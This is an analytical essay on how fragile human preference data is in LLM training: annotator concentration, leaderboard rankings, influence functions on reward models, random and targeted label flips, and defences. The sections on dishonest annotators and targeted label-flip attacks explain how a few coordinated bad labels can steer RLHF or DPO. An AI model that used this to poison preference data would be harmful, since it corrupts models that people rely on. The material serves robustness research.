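Published datasets often depend on a few dozen people or fewer. Roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper behind Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. If the same proportion holds for the roughly 169,000 comparisons Anthropic released, those workers averaged nearly 7,000 each. On a question where ρ is 0.01, each worker's comparisons would provide no more information than 100 independent ones.

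OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The company also hired a separate group who had produced no training data, to test whether the model's answers would also suit other people. This is a good way to check whether the results depend on particular annotators, although both groups were the same kind of contract workers.

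Later datasets are not necessarily less concentrated. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), fewer than 20 trained annotators, plus some of the paper's authors, did the human labelling for a set of reward models. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. For most large models, outsiders can't check how concentrated the labelling was. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis showing that developers virtually stopped reporting on their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

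PRISM is at the other extreme. Its 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations, about five each, and the dataset links every rating to a participant ID. Dropping any one person removes less than 0.1% of the data. The greater risk with such a dataset is that many similar people, rather than one individual, will decide the result.

### Who takes part

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) found that rankings of its 21 models changed with the people sampled. Among 100 participants drawn at random, the collective preference was spread fairly evenly over the top ten models, with no clear leader. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, LLaMA 7B fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of these changes are probably noise, since each region has fewer people than the whole sample.

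They also simulated letting a group of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people choose one model for everybody. Each group picked the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers then checked how a wider population had rated that model. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a worse model. Compared with representative groups of 100 Americans, groups of 100 white Americans picked models that the US population rated slightly higher on average but that people who weren't white rated lower.

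On Arena, the differences between languages look even larger. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, fitted separate rankings to about 89,000 votes in 116 languages. The five leading models moved 5 to 14 places on average between the overall ranking and those for language families, and Grok-4 came last of 52 among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages. But the analysis includes groups with as few as 50 votes, too few to rank 52 models reliably, so small groups will produce big moves even if their members have the same tastes as everyone else.

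Replacing one kind of annotator with another is a more controlled test. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses the MultiPref dataset, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged every pair. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of those pairs. Yet crowdworkers and experts ranked the six models in the same order.

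The ranking held up partly because there were few models and they were mostly well separated. Switching groups changed the difference between two models' win rates by about 2.6 percentage points (one standard deviation). One neighbouring pair was only 0.8 points apart, so it had a 38% chance of swapping. Jha calculates that a change of this size would reorder at least one pair 28% of the time with six models, 86% with ten, and almost always with twenty. The larger figures assume that the models are spread evenly over the same range of win rates. On real leaderboards, models bunch together at the top, which would make swaps even more likely.

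### Nobody has searched for the decisive annotators

No published study appears to search preference data for the smallest set of annotators whose removal reverses a conclusion. Huang and colleagues deleted individual comparisons, regardless of who made them. Bonagiri and colleagues removed annotators at random, which measures how a typical loss of annotators changes a ranking, not how damaging the worst loss could be. Deleting a group chosen in advance, such as everyone from one region, doesn't search for the worst set either. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* draws the same distinction for data points in general, noting that older work on case influence examines the deletion of points the analyst has already picked, without searching for the worst set.

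*ClinicalBench* (2026) compares versions of a system that uses hospital records to answer questions. The comparison used 50 questions and three raters, one of them the lead author. By majority vote, one version led by 24 points. Its lead was 30 points in one outside rater's judgments and 2 points in the other's. The same version is ahead in both cases, but whether its advantage is large or negligible depends on the rater.

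Arena's 2025 release of votes can't be used for this test because, as Moondra and colleagues note, it doesn't identify voters, and one person may have voted many times. Arena could presumably run the test, since its filter for anomalous voting works user by user. HelpSteer2 first came out without individual labels, so Jha lists it as unusable for comparing annotators.

MT-bench would be a good first dataset to test. It identifies 65 annotators, so there are 45,825 ways to remove one, two or three of them. Even at one second per fit, trying them all would take about 13 hours, so no approximation would be needed. The dataset has 3,355 comparisons, or about 52 per annotator. The best search so far changed the leader by deleting 92 comparisons, so removing two average annotators could be enough only if nearly all their comparisons helped keep GPT-4 in first place. The true number is probably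 larger, but some annotators may have made many more comparisons than others.

### Annotators with an agenda

An annotator who wants a particular result can affect the outcome more than one whose preferences are merely unusual. In the example with 20 people, suppose one annotator slightly prefers B and would honestly choose A 247 times and B 253 times. If that person instead chooses B all 500 times, A's lead of 200 becomes a lead of 294 for B. Reversing the result by removing annotators would take three people.

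*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under one existing training method, a single dishonest annotator can make the result almost as bad as possible. The proof assumes that each annotator has a personal reward function, a weighted sum of known features of a response, and that the aim is a model that serves the annotators well on average. In the paper's example, the dishonest annotator disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains great influence over the trained model by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

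A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting. With k annotators, any such method may deliver only 1/k of the best achievable average benefit in the worst case, which is 5% for 20 annotators. The proof treats training as an election. A theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, and either kind of rule can serve most people badly.

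To get around this, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can adjust the average of each feature independently of the others. They then fit a separate reward function for each annotator and take the median weight for each feature. If five annotators' weights are 0.9, 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 50, the mean is 10.84 but the median is 1.1. To allow for uncertainty in the estimates, they optimise the model against the least favourable plausible medians.

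This approach needs many comparisons from each person. With d features and n comparisons per annotator, the remaining incentive to lie is on the order of √(d/n) times a factor for how well the annotator's comparisons cover the possible responses. With the 4,096 features of a LLaMA 7B reward model and 500 comparisons per annotator, √(d/n) is already about 2.9, too large for a useful guarantee. The method would suit a reward function with only a few features much better.

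Exaggerating the strength of their preferences seems to be the main way annotators can manipulate the result. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers annotators who always choose the response they prefer, however slight the preference. They can lie about which response they prefer, but not about how strongly they prefer it. As annotators approach this consistency, ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof voting rule. Real annotators are less consistent, which leaves them room to exaggerate.

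### More annotators per pair, or more pairs?

A project with a fixed budget can collect several judgements on each pair or spread them over more pairs. Suppose M annotators share the work equally and each of N pairs gets K judgements. If the goal is a model's average win rate, the variance of the estimate is roughly

V_person/M + V_pair/N + V_label/(NK)

where the three V terms measure how much results vary between people, between pairs, and between repeated judgements of the same pair. The budget fixes NK, so raising K lowers N and increases the middle term without reducing the others. One judgement per pair is therefore best for this purpose. The first term falls only if the project recruits more people.

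For example, suppose that support for A varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points around a mean of 50%. Ignoring differences between people, 1,000 judgements on 1,000 pairs give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, while five judgements on each of 200 pairs give 2.0 points.

A large study of machine translation supports this. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings from 13 professional translators and used them to simulate thousands of smaller studies. They measured how often a repeat study would preserve the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly in the first. They recommend collecting one rating per item on as many items as possible, giving raters equal workloads, and having the same person rate every system's translation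 of a given text. The last recommendation prevents a system from losing because it was assigned a harsh rater. A side-by-side comparison already provides this protection for the two models it includes.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for predicting how panels will label emotions. Spreading labels across items worked better than concentrating them at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was significant at 14. Each extra label on the same item helped less than the one before. On one dataset, the first additional label reduced the prediction error by 0.583 and the next by 0.221.

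Other studies recommend the opposite. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed total number of ratings, using fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each could make results more reproducible. Results from Pandita and colleagues help explain the conflict. On two datasets about safety and offensive language, measures of how well a model matched the full spread of people's answers often worked best with 40 to 100 ratings per item. On the toxicity comments, measures that used only the most common label usually worked best with a single rating per item.

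Whether to collect more pairs or more judgements per pair therefore depends on the conclusion being drawn. A leaderboard that ranks models by average preference should use more pairs from more people. Finding out which response most people prefer on a particular question, or how divided they are, requires many judgements on that question.

### Giving each annotator their own parameters

The usual Bradley–Terry likelihood adds up comparisons regardless of who made them. One alternative is to estimate each annotator's labeling habits along with the quality of the responses. Bonagiri and colleagues do this with a table for each annotator of how often that person gives each label to responses of each true quality. The procedure starts from majority labels, estimates each annotator's table, uses the tables to recalculate how likely each item is to be good, and repeats until the estimates stop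 changing. A response then gets partial credit according to that probability.

Such a model can overrule a majority. Suppose three annotators who are right 60% of the time call a response good and two who are right 90% of the time call it bad. If good and bad responses are equally common, the odds that it's good are

(0.6/0.4)³ × (0.1/0.9)² ≈ 0.042

or about a 4% chance. In tests with simulated annotators of mixed reliability and on real datasets including MT-bench, Bonagiri and colleagues got more stable rankings this way than from majority votes. But the method assumes that every item has a true quality, and it judges annotators by how well they fit the others. Someone with an unusual but sincere taste may look unreliable. Discounting that person can make the ranking more stable while making it less representative.

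In *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, Zhang and Chen (2025) combine ratings without modeling each rater's habits. They compare only scores given by the same rater, so it doesn't matter if one person's 70 is another's 90, and they look for the ranking that agrees with as many of those comparisons as possible. Finding the best ranking is NP-hard, so they use an approximate search, which they tested on tennis results and sushi rankings.

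The guarantee requires every rater to be more likely than not to follow the same overall order on every pair, though raters can differ freely in how strongly they prefer one item to another. The 20 annotators in the example don't meet this requirement if their recorded splits reflect their true preferences, because three favour A and 17 favour B.

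## How far does a reward model depend on a few comparisons?

A reward model can score any response to any prompt, so it has a separate removal count for each pair of responses. This count is the smallest number of training comparisons whose deletion reverses which response the model scores higher. It may be tiny for two similar answers and very large for a good answer paired with gibberish.

### When the features are fixed

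In the simplest reward model, a pretrained network turns each prompt x and response y into a list of numbers φ(x, y), and training sets only the weights θ on those numbers:

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

Let v_n be the features of the preferred response in comparison n minus those of the rejected one. The model gives the recorded choice the probability

p_n = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ · v_n))

This is the same logistic regression as on a leaderboard, with v_n in place of a row of 1s, −1s and 0s. A leaderboard is the special case in which the only features are which model wrote the response. The influence score therefore has the same form. For two responses a and b to one prompt, let u = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b), so that the reward gap between them is θ · u. Then

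ψ_n = uᵀH⁻¹v_n(1 − p_n), where H = Σ p_m(1 − p_m)v_m v_mᵀ

The last factor of ψ_n is again the surprise in the recorded choice, and the rest of the AMIP procedure is unchanged.

Suppose there are two features, accuracy and length. In 2,000 comparisons the responses differ only in accuracy, and the accurate one wins 1,500 times. In another 2,000 they differ only in length, and the longer one wins 1,480 times. The fitted weights are

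accuracy: log(1500/500) ≈ 1.099
length: log(1480/520) ≈ 1.046

The model therefore scores an accurate short answer 0.053 higher than an inaccurate long one. Deleting one of the 520 wins for a shorter answer raises the weight on length by about 1/520, so the linear estimate is that 28 deletions would reverse the ranking. The exact number is 27, or 0.7% of the data.

No annotator in this example compared an accurate short answer with an inaccurate long one. The 27 deleted comparisons don't involve accuracy, yet deleting them reverses which answer the reward model scores higher on every prompt that offers this trade-off. On a leaderboard, the same number of deletions might swap the ranks of two models.

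The method also works for DPO if the language model's only adjustable part is a set of weights on fixed features. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) show in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* that the quantity inside the logistic function is then β(θ · v_n − b_n), where β sets how strongly the model is pulled toward the reference model and b_n is a constant that depends on the reference model.

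The linear estimates are less trustworthy for a reward model than for a leaderboard. A reward model's features can take any value, so a comparison can be an outlier of the kind that makes AMIP fail in linear regression. A reward model also has many more weights. With 4,096 features and 15,000 comparisons, the average leverage is 0.27, compared with about 0.001 for the 2024 Arena file, and the one-step Newton correction raises a typical influence score by more than a third. With that many features, some set of weights may reproduce every recorded choice. The likelihood then has no maximum, and the removal count depends on the penalty the developer adds to keep the weights finite.

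### When the whole network learns

Developers usually train the network's internal weights as well as its last layer, so deleting a comparison changes both the features and the last layer's weights on them.

The influence score is derived at the best fit, where small changes in the weights no longer improve the likelihood. But a neural network has many sets of weights that fit about equally well, and training often stops before reaching any of them. Wu, for example, made only one pass through the data. So the influence score describes an idealised version of the network near its final weights, and a retrained network may end up with different weights.

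The matrix H is also too large to compute. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained about 42 million weights, so their H would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. They trained with LoRA, which saves computation by leaving the original network unchanged and adjusting a small set of added weights. To approximate influence scores, they used DataInf, which averages many simple inverses instead of inverting one large average and needs only dot products between gradients (the lists of how each comparison's loss responds to each weight). They compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which cut the computing time for 100,000 comparisons from 28.8 hours to 11.1. The resulting scores closely matched those from DataInf without compression, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.93 in two experiments, but nobody can check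 either set against exact influence scores on a model this large.

Refitting is also a weaker check for a reward model than for a leaderboard, which takes about a second to refit and always gives the same answer. Retraining a reward model takes hours of computing, and two runs on identical data differ because training shuffles the comparisons and picks some starting weights at random.

Suppose the reward gap between two responses has mean g and standard deviation t across training runs. If g is half of t, about 31% of runs will produce a model that scores the other response higher, even when no comparisons are deleted. A reversal in one retrained model is therefore poor evidence that the deleted comparisons mattered. Developers would have to train several models with the comparisons and several without. If the deletions shift the average gap by half of t, developers would need 32 runs of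 each kind for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

A sensible removal count for a neural network is the number of comparisons you would have to delete to reverse the average gap over many training runs. Freezing the trained network and refitting only its last layer takes less computation. You can check that answer exactly, but it applies to a simpler model than the one the developer will use.

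### Influence functions on real reward models

Min and colleagues used influence scores to look for biased labels. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and flipped 6.56% of them, all cases where the annotator had preferred the shorter response. In a second set of 15,000, they flipped 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic response (the one that flattered or agreed with the user more). They then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B and scored each comparison by its effect on total loss over a separate validation set, instead of its effect on one reward gap. For the length test, this validation set contained 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred response was shorter.

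A random flipped comparison received a higher harm score than a random unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for sycophancy. Four other scoring methods reached at most 62%. But flips are rare, so even a good score produces many false alarms. A cut-off that catches 80% of the length flips also flags 34% of the other comparisons, and only one in seven of the roughly 5,500 flagged comparisons is a flip.

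The choice of validation set determines which comparisons look harmful. When Min and colleagues used validation comparisons in which the longer response had won, the 80% fell to 20%, and the labels they had corrupted now scored among the most helpful.

Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original labels. Four reviewers, two of whom co-wrote the paper, reread the 100 comparisons with the most harmful scores and disagreed with the recorded choice in 47, compared with 13 in a random 100. Min and colleagues call these labels wrong, but agreement on HH-RLHF is low, so some of the 47 are probably differences in taste.

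To check the scores by retraining, they flipped the labels that looked most harmful instead of deleting them. Flipping 9.84% of the labels in the length experiment gave these results:

| Training labels | Accuracy when the shorter response won | Accuracy when the longer response won | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |
| With 6.56% biased flips | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
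| After flipping the most harmful 9.84% | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |

The last column weights the two groups by size, and every figure in it is worse than guessing. The influence scores clearly identified labels that affect the model's preference for length, but the model was no better at evaluating responses afterwards. The 64.1% is also inflated because it comes from the same comparisons that produced the scores. The sycophancy model did improve, from about 64% to 70% overall, though on only 321 comparisons.

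In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) deleted comparisons from a reward model's training data and retrained the model. They used a model based on Llama-3.2-1B and about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries from the public TL;DR dataset. To save computing, they left out the original posts, so the model couldn't measure whether a summary was faithful to its post. They scored each training comparison by its average effect on the loss for 100 validation comparisons.

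Deleting the most harmful 10% of comparisons raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. With 1,000 test comparisons, the standard error of each accuracy figure is also about 1.5 points, so this gain isn't significant. Deleting the most helpful 30%, roughly 2,550 comparisons, had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy to about 56%.

Removing the comparisons ranked highest by gradient similarity, a cruder method, lowered accuracy more than removing those ranked highest by influence score. Gradient similarity leaves out H and measures only whether a training comparison pushes the weights in the same direction as the validation comparisons do. Removing the 30% of training comparisons that it rated most helpful cut accuracy to chance. The influence scores therefore failed to identify the most damaging set of that size, and a removal count based on them could be well above the true minimum.

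Neither study measured a removal count. Min and colleagues didn't delete any data. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias deleted fixed shares of the data and measured average accuracy, but didn't look for the smallest set whose removal would reverse a particular preference. A first test could use the frozen-network method on a few hundred pairs of responses, then retrain the whole network several times for the most fragile pairs.

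### What happens when labels are wrong

Researchers have studied flipped labels more than deleted ones. Wu trained reward models based on DeBERTa (86 million weights) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion weights) on 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, after flipping the labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu measured the reward signal by the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses on 8,552 test pairs with unflipped labels.

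By a fitted curve, the signal halved when 16.3% of the labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. That is about 26,000 and 52,000 comparisons. DeBERTa's accuracy changed much less:

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs on which the preference reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% |

Randomly flipping fewer than half of the labels should pull a recorded preference toward 50% without reversing it, much as annotators who vote backwards do. With 20% of labels flipped, a 90% preference becomes 74%. The reward gap falls from 2.2 to about 1.0, but the same response still has the higher reward.

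This arithmetic implies that the gap should halve by the time 25% of labels are flipped, so it doesn't explain Gemma's 32.6%. Wu suggests that larger models are more robust. The experiment also included no flip rates between 30% and 50%, so the 32.6% estimate is sensitive to the shape of the curve.

The last column of the table shows that, with 10% of the labels flipped, the model changed its preference on 11.3% of test pairs (about 970). Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because most of these changes offset each other, with roughly 6.1% of pairs going from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these reversals would probably have happened even if the model had been retrained on clean labels, so they can't all be attributed to the flipped labels.

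Noisy labels also made the model rely more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were flipped.

The effect of wrong labels on a reward model depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu flipped the 30% of comparisons with the smallest reward gaps, DeBERTa's preference changed on 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as when half of all labels were flipped at random. Flipping the 30% with the largest gaps changed its preference on 23%. First-order influence estimates aren't reliable for 48,000 simultaneous changes, and they might give the opposite ranking, since a flipped label is most surprising when the gap is large.

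### Why a few bad labels can still matter

These results are compatible with research showing that a limited number of deliberately chosen bad labels can steer a model, because of how the effects of flipped labels add up when features are fixed. Yang and colleagues use the fact that flipping comparison n always shifts its gradient by the same multiple of v_n, whatever the current weights are. The combined push from K flips is therefore proportional to the sum of their v_n.

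The combined effect of flipping K randomly chosen comparisons has two parts. One opposes the preferences the model learned from the data, weakening them without redirecting them. The other pushes the model in a random direction and grows only with the square root of K, because the individual pushes mostly cancel. If all the flips push the same way, nothing cancels and the effect grows in proportion to K, so a hundred flips can have a hundred times the effect of one, instead of about ten times.

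The biased labels of Min and colleagues fall between these cases, because they all favour long answers but weren't chosen for maximum effect. Flipping 984 labels this way lowered accuracy by 8.6 points on comparisons that the shorter response had won. Accuracy over all comparisons fell by about two points, because the model got better at the ones that the longer response had won.

Reversing a reward model's ranking of one pair among Wu's 8,552 also changes its average accuracy by only about 0.01 percentage points. A model can therefore pass every accuracy test even if its ranking of the answers to a particular question depends on a handful of comparisons. Evidence that the model tolerates thousands of random errors doesn't show how few comparisons would have to be removed to reverse that ranking.

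Some real errors are both large and systematic. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI ratings. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. Nobody noticed the bug for months, until someone inspected the data by hand.

### From the reward to the final model

How much a reversed preference matters depends on how the developer uses the reward. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so even a tiny change in the scores changes the choice if it puts a different response first.

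Reinforcement learning is more gradual. With a penalty of strength β for drifting from the reference model, the best possible language model satisfies

odds(a over b) = reference odds × exp((r(x, a) − r(x, b))/β)

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give response a or b, and β is 0.1. If deleting a few comparisons changes the reward gap from +0.01 to −0.01, the probability of a relative to b falls only from 52.5% to 47.5%. A change from +0.2 to −0.2 would lower it from 88% to 12%. If label errors halve every gap, the effect is the same as doubling the penalty β, so the trained model stays closer to the reference model.

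Wu tested best-of-N selection with 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Reward models trained on flipped labels picked the responses, and the model trained on clean labels scored them. When the clean model picked the responses, the average score rose by 0.335. This gain shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%. Even so, every reward model gave its own choices higher scores as N grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady progress. The clean model isn't an independent measure of quality, however, because it was trained on the same HH-RLHF data and may share its biases.

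Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a language model all the way through. They applied DPO to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. A separate reward model then compared the results with those of ordinary DPO on unflipped labels, where 50% means equally good:

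| Training method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| DPO corrected for a known flip rate (rDPO) | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Reliability weights | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Ordinary DPO got steadily worse. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a larger loss from a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler, in which 10% more flips could lower the win rate by 30%.

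Part of the decline may come from the model learning the right preferences less strongly. A correction that scales the training signal back up should help, and rDPO did reverse some of the decline. But rDPO was given the true flip rate, which developers don't normally know.

### Trimming and reweighting comparisons

The most direct defence is to remove the comparisons that could do the most damage. Yang and colleagues rank comparisons by the length of v_n, which measures how much the two responses differ, and drop the top K. The ranking doesn't use the labels, so flipping labels can't change which comparisons are dropped. A softer version keeps all the comparisons but gives the top K less weight.

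They tested this on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, another public dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped and a simple model with 384 fixed features. They measured the trained model's distance from one trained on clean data by KL divergence, which is zero for identical models. When the flips were in the comparisons with the longest v_n, trimming reduced this distance from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version reduced it to 0.064. When the flips were instead chosen to produce a particular outcome, trimming reduced the distance by only 9.3% compared with a version that had the same penalty on the weights but no trimming.

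The guarantee requires K to be at least the number of bad labels. But a large K can also discard useful data, because comparisons between very different responses can be the most informative. At lower flip rates, the loss of good data sometimes outweighed the protection against bad labels.

Reliability weights try to identify the bad labels themselves. Luo and colleagues give each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1 and set the probability of the recorded label to

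wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)

where p is the model's probability for that choice. A weight of 1 trusts the label, 1/2 ignores it and 0 reverses it. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating the weights, with a penalty that keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label strongly enough.

In the table above, this method outperformed ordinary DPO on clean labels at every flip rate. It did so even with no flips, so part of its advantage must come from something other than repairing flipped labels. It caught only about 30% of the flips, and at least half of the comparisons it flagged were unflipped.

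One label per pair can't support much better detection. Luo and colleagues prove that, if a label is equally likely to be flipped or not, even someone who knows the true reward gap d will misjudge it with probability at least

1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer the lower-scored response 27% of the time when the reward gap is 1, and 12% of the time when it is 2. Correctly classifying every label among n comparisons requires gaps of about log n. For 20,000 comparisons that is roughly 10, so nearly everyone would have to agree on every pair.

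Xu and colleagues use the same mixture but predict the chance of a flip from features of the pair, such as the length of the responses, how predictable their wording is, and the current reward gap. This lets the method learn from similar comparisons instead of evaluating each label in isolation. It works only if those features predict mistakes. If people disagree more about long answers, the method may count their disagreement as error.

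All methods that distrust surprising labels carry this risk. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer a detailed answer, 10% prefer a concise one, and 10% of all labels get flipped by accident. The recorded votes for the concise answer are then

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

of the total. Half are sincere choices by the minority and half are accidents. A filter that deletes them all removes as many real preferences as mistakes, and one that reverses them trains the model on the opposite of what the minority wanted. Trimming by the length of v_n doesn't single out dissenters in this way, but it could still remove most of the data on a rare topic or language if those responses have unusual features.

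Knowing which annotator made each comparison would help separate deliberate choices of concise answers from accidental ones, because annotators who like concise answers will choose them repeatedly, while accidents should be scattered across annotators.

### Training on disagreement

When several people have judged the same pair, the developer can train on the share who chose each response instead of the majority's choice. If three of four annotators prefer A, this soft label is 0.75, and training moves the gap between the two responses' rewards toward a finite value. Training on the majority label would keep widening the gap. Soft labels also spread influence across the annotators, since each of the four supplies only a quarter of the label.

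Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared soft labels with majority labels in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, using datasets with several judgements per pair. Soft labels produced smaller reward gaps, as expected, but their effect on accuracy was mixed. Reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on MultiPref scored 71.7% on RewardBench, a standard test, with soft labels and 75.9% with majority labels. Those trained on HelpSteer3 scored 79.4% with soft labels and 77.7% with majority labels.

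A small gap has two possible meanings, however. Everyone may think the responses are about equally good, or half may love the first and half the second. An ordinary reward model gives both cases the same score. Variance-aware models instead predict a mean reward r and a spread s for each response, so that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Comparisons alone can't determine both quantities, because doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

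Fang and colleagues fix this with two anchors, a low and a high quality threshold, and labels for whether each response passes them. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, a response that passes the low one with probability 84% and the high one with probability 50% has a mean quality of 1 and a spread of 1. If the probability of passing the low threshold is 69% instead, and the other stays at 50%, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2.

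After training on MultiPref, models using the method reached between 78.4% and 82.1% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for the same kind of model without anchors. But the anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from AI judges, so some of the improvement may come from the extra information about quality in those labels. For the same reason, the spread may not match how much people disagree.

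Soft labels and anchors both seemed to help in reinforcement learning. When the reward model used majority labels, or a spread without anchors, the language model soon began to exploit its errors and gave worse responses. With anchors, performance stayed stable. In best-of-N selection, Fang and colleagues got better results by ranking responses on a low estimate of their reward, such as r − s, than on the mean. That rule favours responses with a small predicted spread. If the spread does reflect human disagreement, the rule will choose an answer that nobody minds over one that a minority strongly prefers.
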